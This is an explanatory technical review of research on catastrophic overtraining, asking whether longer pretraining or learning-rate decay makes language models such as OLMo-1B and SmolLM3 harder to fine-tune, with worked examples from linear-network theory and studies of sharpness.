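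Using the same recipes and tests, Springer and colleagues saw no reversal in 7-billion-parameter OLMo models pretrained on up to 3 trillion tokens. They also fine-tuned a checkpoint at 3.9 trillion, but left it and Amber out of their summary. OLMo-1B is the only public run for which they specifically describe a reversal. Their other evidence comes from models of 15 to 90 million parameters that they trained from scratch.

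Springer and colleagues have presented this limitation and the general claim differently over time. In an abstract for a 2025 workshop, they called catastrophic overtraining "both fundamental and universal". In their abstract for the International Conference on Machine Learning in July 2025, they wrote more cautiously that extended pretraining "can make models harder to fine-tune". The headline numbers for OLMo-1B are the same as in the March preprint. But the main text of the conference version omits the preprint's summary of the 7B result, so someone who reads only that text could easily conclude that the reversal is more widespread than the evidence shows.

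The 7B models may show no reversal simply because they were trained on too few tokens for their size. At 3.9 trillion tokens, OLMo 2 7B had been trained on about 560 tokens per parameter. OLMo-1B passed that ratio at about 0.56 trillion tokens, long before its scores began to fall. Amber's last checkpoint, at about 190 tokens per parameter, corresponds to an even earlier point in OLMo-1B's run.

To match OLMo-1B's ratio at any given checkpoint, a 7B model needs seven times as many tokens:

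| Point in OLMo-1B's run | Tokens per parameter | Equivalent budget for a 7B model |
|---|---|---|
| Checkpoint before the decline | 2,353 | 16.5 trillion |
| Reported inflection point | 2,500 | 17.5 trillion |
| Last checkpoint | 3,094 | 21.7 trillion |

These budgets are about four to five times the length of OLMo 2 7B's pretraining, but some commercial models come close to them. Meta trained Llama 3 8B on 15 trillion tokens, or 1,875 per parameter, which is almost exactly the ratio of OLMo-1B's fourth checkpoint. If this ratio determined when extra pretraining starts to make the fine-tuned model worse, Llama 3 8B would have stopped a little short of that point.

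The evidence doesn't establish that the ratio of tokens to parameters is what matters. OLMo 2 7B passed 2.5 trillion tokens without a reversal, which is evidence against a fixed threshold at that point for every model. But the OLMo-1B and OLMo 2 7B runs also differ in data, architecture and learning-rate schedule, and larger models might be less vulnerable whatever the ratio. Even within OLMo-1B, the ratio can't be the whole explanation, because the AlpacaEval score had fallen at a checkpoint where the image score was still rising.

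SmolLM3 could provide a better test than the existing 7B results because its pretraining covers the range of tokens per parameter in which OLMo-1B got worse. At about 7.1 trillion tokens, the 3-billion-parameter model reaches the ratio OLMo-1B had before its decline, and at about 9.3 trillion, well before pretraining ends, it reaches OLMo-1B's final ratio. Hugging Face released around two dozen checkpoints between those points. If the ratio controls the effect, instruction-tuned scores should start to fall in that range. Researchers would need to check that the data mixture didn't change partway through it, and to confirm any fall in another run.

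### Why did Sun and Dredze find a plateau?

Sun and Dredze found that fine-tuned scores for the same run levelled off at about 1.8 trillion tokens, and they didn't report a later decline. Their experiment differed from Springer and colleagues' in several ways.

| | Sun and Dredze | Springer and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Late checkpoints (thousands of steps) | 342, 424, 505, 592, 738 and the final release | 358, 447, 561 and 738 |
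| Fine-tuning data | Four sets of 6,000 task examples; TÜLU version 2 | Anthropic-HH; TÜLU version 1; LLaVA |
| Learning rates tried | 2×10⁻⁷ to 2×10⁻⁵ | 10⁻⁶ to 2×10⁻⁴ for instruction tuning |
| Examples per update | 8 | 256 |
| Fine-tuning runs per setting | One | Three, averaged |
| Main measures | Accuracy and overlap with a reference text | AlpacaEval win rate, image score and accuracy |

The most important difference is probably what they measured. Sun and Dredze's plateau is clearest on tasks such as MNLI, where the base model performs at about chance, so fine-tuning can hardly make it worse. Many of the declines that Springer and colleagues found are on ARC, HellaSwag and PIQA, where the base model is already fairly good and fine-tuning can do damage. Both could be right if fine-tuned skills level off while forgetting gets worse. This doesn't explain the fall on AlpacaEval, though,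 which tests instruction following, the skill that fine-tuning was meant to teach.

The learning rates may matter too. Sun and Dredze used 2×10⁻⁶ for TÜLU at every checkpoint, while the highest rate in the other experiment was 100 times larger. A higher rate usually changes the weights more and causes more forgetting. But processing 8 examples per update instead of 256 means 32 times as many updates per pass over the same data, so we can't tell from the rates alone which recipe changed the model more.

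The two groups reach different conclusions about forgetting. Sun and Dredze suggest that the amount of pretraining may not affect how fine-tuning changes performance on other datasets for the same task. But they average these changes over all the checkpoints, which would hide a gradual increase. They also found that base model scores had stopped improving by step 342,000, whereas Springer and colleagues report improvement throughout. One group could have read small late improvements as a plateau and the other as a rise, especially on different tests.

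Noise could account for much of the remaining disagreement. On the tasks with flat base scores, Sun and Dredze's average gain drops by 3.3 points at step 738,000, the same checkpoint where the reversal appeared in the other experiment. But in the final release, which they tested separately, the gain is 2.6 points higher again.

The tasks that the model had already learned in pretraining show the opposite pattern. On these tasks, the average gain is 0.027 at step 592,000, 0.021 at step 738,000 and −0.005 in the final release. Step 738,000 is already 3.1 trillion tokens into the run, so the final release is probably almost the same model. Yet between the two, the average gain falls by 2.6 points on these tasks and rises by 2.6 points on the other group. Most of that difference is likely to be noise, unless Ai2 changed something at the very end of training.

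A swing of 2.6 points is about as large as the reversal. Sun and Dredze fine-tuned only once per setting, so they couldn't reliably detect a decline of 2 or 3%, or rule one out. Averaging three runs would reduce the typical swing to about 1.5 points if the noise were similar. The noise may well be smaller with the larger datasets that Springer and colleagues used, but a result that rests on one late checkpoint still needs repeating.

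Repeating the experiment would take fairly little compute for a model this small, and OLMo-1B has many more public checkpoints than either group used. Researchers could fine-tune ten or so checkpoints between 1.9 and 3.1 trillion tokens, with several runs at each and a finer grid of learning rates. A steady decline across neighbouring checkpoints would be much stronger evidence of a reversal than a low score at the last one. If the scores instead fluctuated by 2 or 3 points, Sun and Dredze's plateau would be the better description.

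## Why would longer pretraining make a model more fragile?

Springer and colleagues attribute OLMo-1B's decline to progressive sensitivity, meaning that a weight change of a fixed size does more damage to a model that has been pretrained for longer. Longer pretraining would then improve the base model but also make the improvement easier to destroy. They looked for this effect in small language models they trained themselves, then proved that it occurs in a much simpler linear network. The experiments are good evidence that sensitivity grows with pretraining in small language models, but the proof supports weaker conclusions about real models than its wording suggests.

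### Small models trained from scratch

The final learning rate varies with the token count between OLMo-1B's checkpoints. To avoid this, Springer and colleagues trained separate models on 4, 8, 16, 32, 64 and 128 billion tokens of C4, a collection of web text, and used a cosine schedule that lowered the learning rate to zero by the end of every run. They did this for models with 15, 30 and 90 million parameters.

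The main results are for 30-million-parameter models pretrained on about 130 to 4,300 tokens per parameter, so the longest run exceeds OLMo-1B's final ratio of 3,094. The six are finished models rather than checkpoints of one run, which makes the comparison closer to the choice a developer faces when deciding how long to pretrain.

To see how much of its pretraining a model kept, they measured its perplexity on C4 text it hadn't seen. Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss per token, so lower is better. A perplexity of 20 means the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing evenly among 20 tokens.

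The plotted values are probably losses, not perplexities. Springer and colleagues left out fine-tuning learning rates that pushed C4 "perplexity" to 6 or above, but a model this small would normally have a perplexity of several tens on web text. This doesn't affect where a curve reaches its lowest point, because perplexity rises whenever loss does.

### What random noise does

The simplest test damages each model at random:

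1. Measure the C4 perplexity of a model pretrained on a given number of tokens.
2. Add a random number to every weight, drawn from a normal distribution with mean zero. Its standard deviation is γ times the spread that the layer's weights had before pretraining.
3. Measure the perplexity again. The increase is the model's sensitivity to noise of size γ.
4. Repeat for the other token budgets and for other values of γ, from 0.0025 to 0.04.

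Scaling the noise to the spread of each layer's weights before pretraining keeps the noise the same size across pretraining budgets, while still adding more noise to layers with larger weights.

At each noise level, the increase in perplexity grew with the number of pretraining tokens, while the base model's perplexity fell. The noisy model's perplexity is the base model's perplexity plus this increase, so it falls as long as the base model's perplexity falls faster than the increase grows. The invented losses below show how this produces a U-shaped curve.

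| Pretraining tokens (billions) | Base loss | Damage, weak noise | Loss with weak noise | Damage, strong noise | Loss with strong noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4.00 | 0.02 | 4.02 | 0.05 | 4.05 |
| 8 | 3.80 | 0.03 | 3.83 | 0.10 | 3.90 |
| 16 | 3.65 | 0.05 | 3.70 | 0.18 | 3.83 |
| 32 | 3.55 | 0.07 | 3.62 | 0.30 | 3.85 |
| 64 | 3.48 | 0.10 | 3.58 | 0.46 | 3.94 |
| 128 | 3.44 | 0.13 | 3.57 | 0.68 | 4.12 |

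Each doubling of pretraining improves the base model by less than the one before. With strong noise, the damage overtakes the improvement after 16 billion tokens. This is the inflection point, which here means the bottom of the U-shaped loss curve. With weak noise, the damage also grows at every step, but the loss is still falling at 128 billion tokens.

Springer and colleagues found the same pattern in the real models, where stronger noise made the inflection point come earlier. More pretraining is therefore harmful only if progressive sensitivity outpaces the improvement in the base model, which depends on the size of the later weight change.

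The curvature of the loss around the trained weights accurately predicts the damage from very small amounts of noise, but larger amounts raise the loss well above that prediction.

### Fine-tuning at a fixed learning rate

Fine-tuning changes the weights in a particular direction, so a model might be fragile to noise and still be easy to fine-tune. To compare the effects of noise and fine-tuning, Springer and colleagues needed fine-tuning to change every model by about the same amount, so they fixed the learning rate. In the 30-million-parameter models, the distance that fine-tuning moved the weights was roughly proportional to the learning rate and didn't depend on the length of pretraining.

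They fine-tuned on ten datasets for up to four passes, stopping early when further training didn't help. Eight were classification tasks. They treated the other two, GSM8K and a sample of 5,000 Python files (Starcoder-Python), as text to predict. Models this small can't be expected to solve GSM8K's problems, so a good score on it here means predicting text in the style of worked mathematics solutions.

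Fine-tuning gave results similar to those for noise. At a fixed learning rate, it raised C4 perplexity more in models with more pretraining, on every dataset. At high enough learning rates, C4 perplexity after fine-tuning fell and then rose as pretraining got longer, and the rise began earlier in pretraining when the rate was higher. Perplexity on the fine-tuning task sometimes fell and then rose too.

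This test includes some learning rates that few developers would use. The full set of 27 ranged from 4×10⁻⁶ to 6×10⁻³, and the highest was 20 times the peak pretraining rate. A reversal that appears only at the top of that range matters less in practice. A developer would also normally lower the rate for a model that had become fragile.

### Tuning the learning rate for each model

Springer and colleagues therefore also chose the best learning rate separately for each model, using its perplexity on validation data from the fine-tuning task. They averaged the results over three fine-tuning runs. The table shows, for the six datasets in their main comparison, whether perplexity eventually got worse with longer pretraining.

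| Fine-tuning dataset | Perplexity on the fine-tuning task | Perplexity on C4 |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (mathematics text) | No decline reported | Gets worse |
| Starcoder-Python (code) | No decline reported | Gets worse |
| SIQA (questions about social situations) | No decline reported | No decline reported |
| MR (sentiment of film reviews) | No decline reported | Gets worse |
| RTE (whether one sentence follows from another) | Gets worse | Gets worse |
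| TREC (what kind of answer a question asks for) | Gets worse | No decline reported |

Tuning the learning rate prevented a decline on the target task for four of the six datasets, but it prevented a decline on C4 for only two. As with OLMo-1B, the rate was chosen by the target score alone. A lower rate could delay the decline on C4, but with a somewhat lower target score.

The declines on RTE and TREC are harder to interpret because perplexity depends on a classifier's confidence as well as its accuracy. A model that became more confident in its mistakes would have a worse perplexity even if its accuracy stayed the same.

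Springer and colleagues suggest that the outcome depends on how the best learning rate changes as pretraining gets longer:

| Best fine-tuning learning rate as pretraining continues | Target task | C4 |
|---|---|---|
| Stays about the same | Eventually gets worse | Eventually gets worse |
| Falls slowly | May keep improving | Eventually gets worse |
| Falls quickly | Keeps improving | Keeps improving |

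If the best learning rate for fine-tuning stays the same as pretraining gets longer, fine-tuning changes the weights just as much even though the model is more fragile. If the best rate falls quickly, the smaller weight changes compensate for the extra fragility, and the model can still learn the task.

Most of the results fit this scheme. RTE matches the constant-rate case, SIQA the rapid fall, and GSM8K, Starcoder-Python and MR the slow fall. But none of the three cases covers TREC, where performance got worse on the target task but not on C4. This one exception could be noise, or it could mean that long pretraining sometimes makes a task harder to learn for a reason other than damage to what the model already knew.

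### A linear network under noise

To explain why sensitivity would grow, Springer and colleagues analysed a network that only multiplies its input x by two d × d matrices, giving the output W₁W₂x. In pretraining, the network learns to reproduce a fixed matrix A, and the loss is the sum of the squared differences between the entries of W₁W₂ and those of A. The matrix A can be written as UΣVᵀ, where U and V only rotate or reflect, and Σ stretches or shrinks along d separate directions. The factors by which it does so, σ₁ > σ₂ > … > σ_d > 0, are the singular values of A, which Springer and colleagues call features.

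The network learns large features first. If s is its current value for a feature whose true value is σ, their training equations reduce to

rate of change of s = 4s(σ − s).

While s is tiny, it grows exponentially at a rate of about 4σ, so doubling σ doubles the growth rate. If the weights start close enough to zero, the network almost finishes learning one feature before the next becomes noticeable. This result comes from earlier work by Saxe and colleagues and by Gidel and colleagues. Once the network has learned n features, the loss is σ²ₙ₊₁ + … + σ²_d, so learning feature n lowers it by σₙ².

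Now add independent noise matrices Z₁ and Z₂, whose entries have variance γ². The network computes

(W₁ + Z₁)(W₂ + Z₂) = W₁W₂ + Z₁W₂ + W₁Z₂ + Z₁Z₂.

Because the noise has mean zero and the two noise matrices are independent, the expected loss is the loss without noise plus the expected squared size of each of the last three terms. A feature of size σ has size √σ in each layer, so the terms Z₁W₂ and W₁Z₂ each contribute dγ²(σ₁ + … + σₙ). The term Z₁Z₂ contributes d³γ⁴, regardless of what the network has learned.

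Learning feature n thus adds 2dγ²σₙ of noise damage and removes σₙ² of ordinary error. The net change in the expected loss is

(2dγ² − σₙ)σₙ.

Springer and colleagues state this as a lower bound, but their proof shows that it is the exact change when the first n features are complete and the others are at zero. The damage from a feature is proportional to its size, while the benefit grows with the square of its size, so a feature smaller than 2dγ² does more harm than good.

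In this example, d = 10 and γ² = 0.01, so the threshold is 0.2. The four largest features are 1, 0.5, 0.25 and 0.1. The table leaves out the constant that the other six add to the base loss.

| Features learned | Loss without noise | Damage from noise | Expected loss with noise | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.3225 | 0.10 | 1.4225 | |
| 1 | 0.3225 | 0.30 | 0.6225 | −0.8 |
| 2 | 0.0725 | 0.40 | 0.4725 | −0.15 |
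| 3 | 0.0100 | 0.45 | 0.4600 | −0.0125 |
| 4 | 0 | 0.47 | 0.4700 | +0.01 |

Learning the fourth feature lowers the ordinary loss by 0.01 but adds 0.02 of noise damage, for a net increase in the noisy loss. The remaining six features are even smaller, so learning each of them also raises the noisy loss.

The strength of the noise determines where the curve turns, as it did in the language models. Doubling γ raises the threshold to 0.8, so only the first feature is worth learning, while halving γ lowers it to 0.05, so all four are. The theorem that the loss must eventually rise assumes noise strong enough that dγ² exceeds the smallest feature.

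### Fine-tuning the linear network

For fine-tuning, Springer and colleagues gave the network a second matrix to learn, with the same U and V as the first but different singular values. A feature's value is σ_pre in the pretraining task and σ_ft in the new task. The result is easy to calculate because each feature moves independently of the others, and a feature at zero stays there, since the growth rate 4s(σ − s) is zero when s is zero.

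With enough fine-tuning and no regularization, the value of each feature the network learned in pretraining moves from σ_pre to σ_ft, which adds (σ_ft − σ_pre)² to the loss on the pretraining task. Longer pretraining teaches the network more features, so the total damage grows. This growth is progressive sensitivity, and in the linear network it requires only that the two tasks differ.

Catastrophic overtraining needs a larger difference. Learning feature n in pretraining removes an error of σ_pre², and fine-tuning then adds (σ_ft − σ_pre)². The net effect on the final pretraining loss is

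(σ_ft − σ_pre)² − σ_pre² = σ_ft(σ_ft − 2σ_pre),

which is positive only if σ_ft is more than twice σ_pre. Springer and colleagues call two tasks (α, r)-misaligned if σ_ft exceeds α times σ_pre for every feature after the r-th. If α is large enough, every feature after the r-th adds more damage than it removed, so the loss must keep rising. Their formal theorem uses α = 4, which leaves a margin for approximation errors.

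Regularization adds a penalty, with strength λ, for moving away from the pretrained network. Each learned feature then stops at

(σ_ft + λσ_pre) / (1 + λ),

partway between its old and new values. The distance it moves shrinks by a factor of 1 + λ, and the damage by the square of that. A feature now causes a net loss only if σ_ft exceeds (2 + λ)σ_pre, so stronger regularization delays the inflection point. The formal statement in the paper's appendix has this inequality the wrong way round, but the proof supports the version in the main text.

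Suppose the pretraining features are again 1, 0.5, 0.25 and 0.1, and the new task needs 1, 0.6, 0.45 and 0.4.

| Features learned in pretraining | Pretraining loss after tuning, λ = 0 | New-task loss, λ = 0 | Pretraining loss after tuning, λ = 3 | New-task loss, λ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.323 | 0.723 | 0.323 | 0.723 |
| 2 | 0.083 | 0.363 | 0.073 | 0.368 |
| 3 | 0.060 | 0.160 | 0.013 | 0.188 |
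| 4 | 0.140 | 0 | 0.009 | 0.079 |

Without regularization, the fourth feature more than doubles the final pretraining loss, from 0.060 to 0.140. With λ = 3, that loss keeps falling, but the network no longer learns the new task fully. Its loss on the new task with four features was 0.140 before fine-tuning, so regularization gives up a little over half of the possible improvement.

### How much carries over to language models?

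In the linear network, longer pretraining can damage performance only on the pretraining task. Without regularization, the loss on the new task falls with every feature that pretraining adds, because fine-tuning can't create missing features. The linear network may therefore explain forgetting, but it can't account for the declines on RTE and TREC or for OLMo-1B's decline on AlpacaEval.

Even as a model of forgetting, it is unusual, because longer pretraining does harm only if fine-tuning amplifies a late feature to more than twice its pretrained size. If fine-tuning erased the feature completely, the pretraining loss would only return to what it was before the network learned that feature, so the longer pretraining would be wasted but not harmful. It isn't obvious that instruction tuning does anything similar to the features a language model learns late in pretraining.

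The noise result depends less on the special assumptions, and it holds even if the network learns all its features at once. For a single feature, the noisy loss is (σ − s)² + 2dγ²s plus a constant, which is lowest at s = σ − dγ² as long as that is positive. The last stretch of learning any feature therefore makes the noisy network slightly worse.

The fine-tuning result does depend on learning features in sequence. If an early checkpoint had already learned a little of every feature, fine-tuning for long enough without regularization would move all of them to their new values. Every checkpoint would end up as the same network, so the length of pretraining wouldn't matter. Springer and colleagues avoid this by assuming that the initial weights are tiny and that fine-tuning is too short for unlearned features to grow.

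Even linear networks learn features sequentially only under certain conditions. *The Implicit Bias of Depth* (2019) shows that learning two features of similar size one after the other requires a smaller initialization. *Understanding Incremental Learning with Closed-form Solution to Gradient Flow* (2025) also proves sequential learning only for a sufficiently small initialization. According to the survey *Gradient Flow Equations for Deep Linear Neural Networks* (2025), it isn't clear whether learning stays sequential when all the features influence one another during training. The features in a language model very likely do influence one another in this way.

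Sharing U and V is another strong assumption, because it means that both tasks use exactly the same directions and differ only in how much weight each direction gets. Code and web text, for example, probably share only some features. Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026), in *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*, studied a different toy network in which the two tasks overlap only partly. Fine-tuning with large steps erased many of the pretrained features that the new task didn't need, while small steps preserved more of them. In Springer and colleagues' network, the step size doesn't affect where fine-tuning ends, provided it is small enough for training to be stable. Springer and colleagues use regularization as a stand-in for a lower learning rate, but the two may not behave alike.

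Nonlinear networks can also learn features that pretraining left out. In an experiment in *Two-Timescale Fine-tuning Provably Learns New Features for Two-Layer ReLU Networks* (2026), fine-tuning a pretrained 100-neuron network with a penalty for moving away from its pretrained weights recovered a new feature and barely distorted the old ones. So the steep trade-off in the linear network, where protecting old knowledge always reduces performance on the new task, doesn't apply to all networks.

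Other simple models give different answers about whether longer pretraining helps:

- In *Transfer Learning in Infinite Width Feature Learning Networks* (2025), a linear network keeps its pretrained features fixed and learns a new task on top of them. Pretraining with plenty of data consistently improves the result if the tasks are related.
- Anguita, Locatello and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of How Pretraining Shapes Inductive Bias in Fine-Tuning*, find four regimes of fine-tuning in another kind of linear network. The initial weights before pretraining determine which one applies, and so which new tasks benefit.
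- Nwemadji, Loureiro and Barbier (2026), in *When pre-training hurts LoRA fine-tuning*, prove that strong pretraining can slow down fine-tuning with low-rank adapters, even when the two tasks are well aligned.

The slowdown that Nwemadji and colleagues describe might explain declines on the target task, because it could lower scores after a fixed number of passes without any forgetting.

For these reasons, the proof that overtraining is inevitable in the linear network doesn't establish that it is inevitable in language models. Even in the linear network, the result requires strong noise or a new task that greatly amplifies all the late features, and strong enough regularization removes the reversal. Springer and colleagues conjecture that progressive sensitivity is universal. Their experiments on small models support this for two kinds of weight change, noise and supervised fine-tuning.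 But the SIQA results suggest that sensitivity can grow without ever outpacing the improvement in the base model.

In the linear account of fine-tuning, each feature moves independently, so longer pretraining adds new features that fine-tuning can damage but doesn't make old knowledge more fragile. Researchers could test this by picking out text that a small model already predicted well after 4 billion tokens, then measuring how much fine-tuning harms its predictions on that text at each larger pretraining budget. If the harm kept growing, something other than the addition of new features would have to be responsible.

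Limited capacity is one possible cause, since a small model that fits its pretraining data more closely may have to give up more of that fit to learn anything else. Rofin and colleagues think this can't be the whole explanation, because lowering the fine-tuning learning rate partly prevents forgetting in a model of the same size. They argue instead that decaying the learning rate during pretraining leaves the model in a sharper region of the loss, where the same fine-tuning does more damage. The experiments in *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) also suggest that the token count alone doesn't determine how much a model forgets, since changing how the model was trained reduced forgetting, including in OLMo 2 1B.

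## Is the cause the number of tokens or the decay of the learning rate?

The decay of the learning rate probably explains much of the growing fragility, and the number of tokens alone explains less than the OLMo-1B results suggest. Those results can't separate the two causes, because the later checkpoints had been trained on more tokens and had also reached a lower learning rate.

If OLMo-1B's linear decay ended at about 3.1 trillion tokens, the learning rate was 32% of its peak at 2.35 trillion tokens, just before the decline, and 10% at the last checkpoint. Between these two checkpoints, the token count grew by about a third while the learning rate fell by about two thirds.

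### Sharpness and the edge of stability

Sharpness is how steeply the loss rises when the weights move slightly. The usual measure is the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian (the matrix of the loss's second derivatives), which is the curvature in the direction where the loss curves most.

Suppose a model has a single weight w and the loss is ½hw². Its sharpness is h, and the best value of w is zero. One step of plain gradient descent with learning rate η replaces w with

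w − ηhw = (1 − ηh)w.

The weight approaches zero only if 1 − ηh is between −1 and 1, so h must be below 2/η. Above that limit, each step moves the weight past zero and leaves it further from zero than before.

| Learning rate | Limit on sharpness, 2/η | Factor per step at sharpness 15 | Factor per step at sharpness 25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 20 | −0.5 (settles) | −1.5 (diverges) |
| 0.01 | 200 | 0.85 (settles) | 0.75 (settles) |

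In a neural network, the sharpness changes as the weights move. Cohen and colleagues found in 2021 that during gradient descent with learning rate η, it tends to rise until it reaches about 2/η and then oscillates around that value, a regime called the edge of stability. Lowering the learning rate from 0.1 to 0.01 raises the limit from 20 to 200, so the weights can move into much sharper regions, though they won't necessarily do so.

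But developers don't train language models with plain gradient descent. They estimate the gradient from small batches, usually show the model each text only once, and use adaptive optimizers such as AdamW, which scale each weight's step according to its recent gradients. This scaling accounts for some of the curvature, so 2/η doesn't give the sharpness of a model like OLMo-1B. Rofin and colleagues say there is no definitive proof that language models follow the same pattern, although several studies have found that sharpness rises when the learning rate falls.

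Sharpness matters for fine-tuning because it affects how much damage a weight change does. Watts, Li and colleagues set out the approximation in *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting*. If pretraining has left the gradient close to zero, a small weight change raises the pretraining loss by about

½ × (distance moved)² × (curvature in that direction).

If the curvature doubles, the same fine-tuning update does twice the damage. To keep the damage the same, fine-tuning would have to move the weights about 29% less.

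### What happens when the learning rate falls

Computing Hessian eigenvalues for models with billions of parameters is too expensive, so Rofin and colleagues used a substitute:

1. Take 4,000 texts from the Pile, a public collection of pretraining text.
2. Record the probabilities that a checkpoint gives to each possible next token.
3. Add random noise with a standard deviation of 10⁻⁵ to every weight.
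4. Measure how much the predictions change, using KL divergence (a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another), and average over ten samples of noise.

Random noise points in all directions, so this estimate is closer to the average curvature than to the largest. Pythia-14M is small enough for the sharpness to be calculated exactly, and there the estimate followed the true value closely through pretraining.

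The procedure is also very similar to the noise test that Springer and colleagues used to show progressive sensitivity, so sharpness measured this way is more another measure of progressive sensitivity than a separate cause of it. The new measurements add information about when sharpness grows.

Sharpness increased over pretraining in all five models tested. Two of them, SmolLM3-3B and Apertus-8B, were trained with warmup-stable-decay schedules. In both, sharpness stayed flat while the learning rate was constant and jumped when the learning rate fell.

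Rofin and colleagues then fine-tuned checkpoints for 500 steps on Anthropic-HH and measured the average drop in score on six general tests. At high fine-tuning learning rates, SmolLM3's forgetting rose sharply when its pretraining learning rate began to fall. The results with Tülu 3, a newer instruction dataset, were similar.

SmolLM3's learning rate plateau lasts until about 10 trillion tokens, or 3,300 tokens per parameter, which is beyond the ratio of 3,094 at which OLMo-1B had declined. So a model can pass that ratio without a surge in forgetting, provided its learning rate hasn't fallen. This is good evidence against a fixed threshold in tokens per parameter, but it comes from one run of a larger model. It also concerns only forgetting, so it doesn't show whether SmolLM3 became worse at following instructions.

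Rofin and colleagues also measured how much fine-tuning changed the model's internal representations. At a given layer, they found the main directions along which the activations vary in the base model and in the fine-tuned one, then averaged the angles between the two sets of directions. The average is zero for identical models and grows as the representations drift apart. In SmolLM3, this drift stayed constant across the plateau checkpoints and surged in the cooldown, when forgetting also surged.

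Sharpness could increase this drift in the same way that a higher fine-tuning rate does. Within a single update, Rofin and colleagues found that drift grows roughly in proportion to the length of the step, while the reduction in fine-tuning loss shows diminishing returns. A simplified version of their argument makes the connection clear. If a step of length α reduces the loss by gα − ½hα², and drift is proportional to α, then the drift per unit of loss reduction is proportional to

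1 / (g − ½hα).

The curvature h and the step length α appear only as a product, so doubling the curvature has the same effect as doubling the step length. In OLMo-1B and OLMo 2 1B, fine-tuning a later checkpoint at a fixed learning rate did look much like fine-tuning an earlier one at a higher learning rate.

### Does the decay cause the sharpening?

Rofin and colleagues write that they "technically cannot claim causality". They observed several things changing at once in SmolLM3 and Apertus. Developers often change the data mixture during the cooldown, which could also affect sharpness.

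A direct test did not produce the expected result. Two copies of SmolLM3 from step 3.8 million, about 9 trillion tokens into pretraining, were trained for another 2,000 steps. One copy had a constant learning rate throughout. The other had the same rate for 1,000 steps, after which it was decayed to zero. Sharpness was similar in the two copies and, if anything, fell slightly in both.

The decay in this test covered only about 2 billion tokens, whereas SmolLM3's real cooldown covered about 1 trillion. The extra training also used different data from the original run. Rofin and colleagues give both differences as possible explanations for the result. The result doesn't refute their account, but their causal claim needs support from other evidence.

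Yano, Kiyono and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-Training LLM Without Learning Rate Decay Enhances Supervised Fine-Tuning*, provide a better-controlled comparison. They trained 1B models on 350 billion tokens of the same dataset and varied only the learning-rate schedule. They measured sharpness by the trace of the Hessian, which sums the curvature over all the weights. Sharpness rose steadily under cosine and linear decay, and rose in the final quarter of training under warmup-stable-decay. The decayed models ended two to three times as sharp as the one with no decay. The schedule caused this difference, at least in this model.

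That sharpness may also have made the models worse after fine-tuning, but this is less certain. Across the seven schedules, sharpness and the fine-tuned score had a correlation of −0.71, which is not statistically significant at the usual threshold with only seven models.

Quantization provides another test. It saves memory by storing the weights with fewer bits, typically 4 instead of 16, so each weight is rounded to the nearest available value. Like noise, this rounding changes the weights slightly without any further training. Earlier studies had concluded that quantization does more damage to models trained on more tokens.

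*Training Dynamics Impact Post-Training Quantization Robustness* (Catalan-Tatjer, Ajroldi and Geiping, 2025) argues that learning-rate schedules largely produced that result. In SmolLM3, the proportional increase in loss after quantization rose early in training, stayed fairly level for trillions of tokens, then spiked in the cooldown. In the OLMo 2 models, it grew gradually under the cosine schedule and sharply when the learning rate fell linearly to zero.

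They also trained a 160-million-parameter model on up to 100 billion tokens and started cooldowns at several earlier points, the first at 12 billion. After the cooldown, the models lost about the same amount to quantization, even though the longest run used about eight times as many tokens as the shortest. When they repeated an earlier study's experiment, quantization damage grew noticeably with the number of training tokens under the original cosine schedule. With warmup-stable-decay, it stayed about the same at 160 million parameters and grew more slowly at 70 million.

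The token count may still have some effect, since the smaller, 160-million-parameter model lost slightly more to quantization as training continued at a constant learning rate.

### Why do runs that all end at zero still differ?

The strongest evidence against blaming the final learning rate alone comes from the small models that Springer and colleagues trained from scratch. Every run ended at a learning rate of zero, yet the models trained on more tokens were more sensitive.

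But the runs did differ in how long they spent at low rates. A cosine schedule stretches to fit the run, and when it ends at zero, the rate is below a tenth of its peak for about the last 20% of training. That is about 0.8 billion tokens in a run of 4 billion and 26 billion in a run of 128 billion. If sharpness builds up gradually while the rate is low, it has 32 times as long to do so in the longer run. Both accounts could then be right, and more tokens could make these models more fragile partly because the schedule kept them at low rates for longer.

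This explanation is an inference, since neither group tested it directly, but one experiment in *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting* supports it. Watts and colleagues trained 60-million-parameter models on 192 billion tokens each and varied the length of the final learning-rate decay. When they fine-tuned the models on StarCoder, a code dataset, shorter decays led to less forgetting for the same amount of learning. The shortest decay they tried, 5% of training, led to the least forgetting, although a 20% decay gave the lowest base-model loss.

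There is also some evidence that more tokens can be harmful even without decay. Yano and colleagues pretrained one 1B model without decay on 350 billion tokens and another on 2 trillion. After fine-tuning, the 350-billion-token model scored 43.4 on TruthfulQA (a test of avoiding common falsehoods) and 35.9 on MMLU. The 2-trillion-token model scored 38.7 and 34.5, although it was the better base model on their common-sense and question-answering tests. However, it was also trained with four times as many tokens per step. Its validation loss was higher too (2.625 versus 2.431), which suggests that the data or the validation text was different. The two runs were not designed to compare token counts, so the drop is weak evidence.

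A cleaner experiment would train one model at a constant learning rate, start a cooldown of the same length in tokens from several points, and fine-tune each resulting model. If the models with more pretraining still forgot more, time at low learning rates couldn't be the reason. Making the cooldown a fixed percentage of the run wouldn't separate the two explanations, because longer runs would again spend longer at low rates.

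### Pretraining without decay

If learning rate decay makes a model harder to fine-tune, pretraining without decay should help. Yano and colleagues tested this on models with the Llama 3 architecture and 1 or 8 billion parameters. They pretrained some with a constant learning rate and others with cosine, linear or warmup-stable-decay schedules. They then fine-tuned every model on the Tülu 3 mixture, trying a wide range of learning rates for each and keeping the one that gave the best AlpacaEval score.

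They repeated the comparison with a midtraining stage, in which the constant-rate model also kept its learning rate constant. The table compares that model with the best decayed model on each measure.

| Model | Pretraining tokens | Midtraining tokens | Increase in base loss without decay | Base task average: no decay / best with decay | Fine-tuned average: no decay / best with decay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
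| 1B | 350 billion | None | 0.071 | 58.0 / 59.7 | 54.4 / 54.1 |
| 8B | 500 billion | None | 0.127 | 66.3 / 67.1 | 55.0 / 53.9 |
| 1B | 2 trillion | None | 0.048 | 60.7 / 62.2 | 50.4 / 49.7 |
| 1B | 350 billion | 150 billion | 0.062 | 42.1 / 42.2 | 36.2 / 35.4 |
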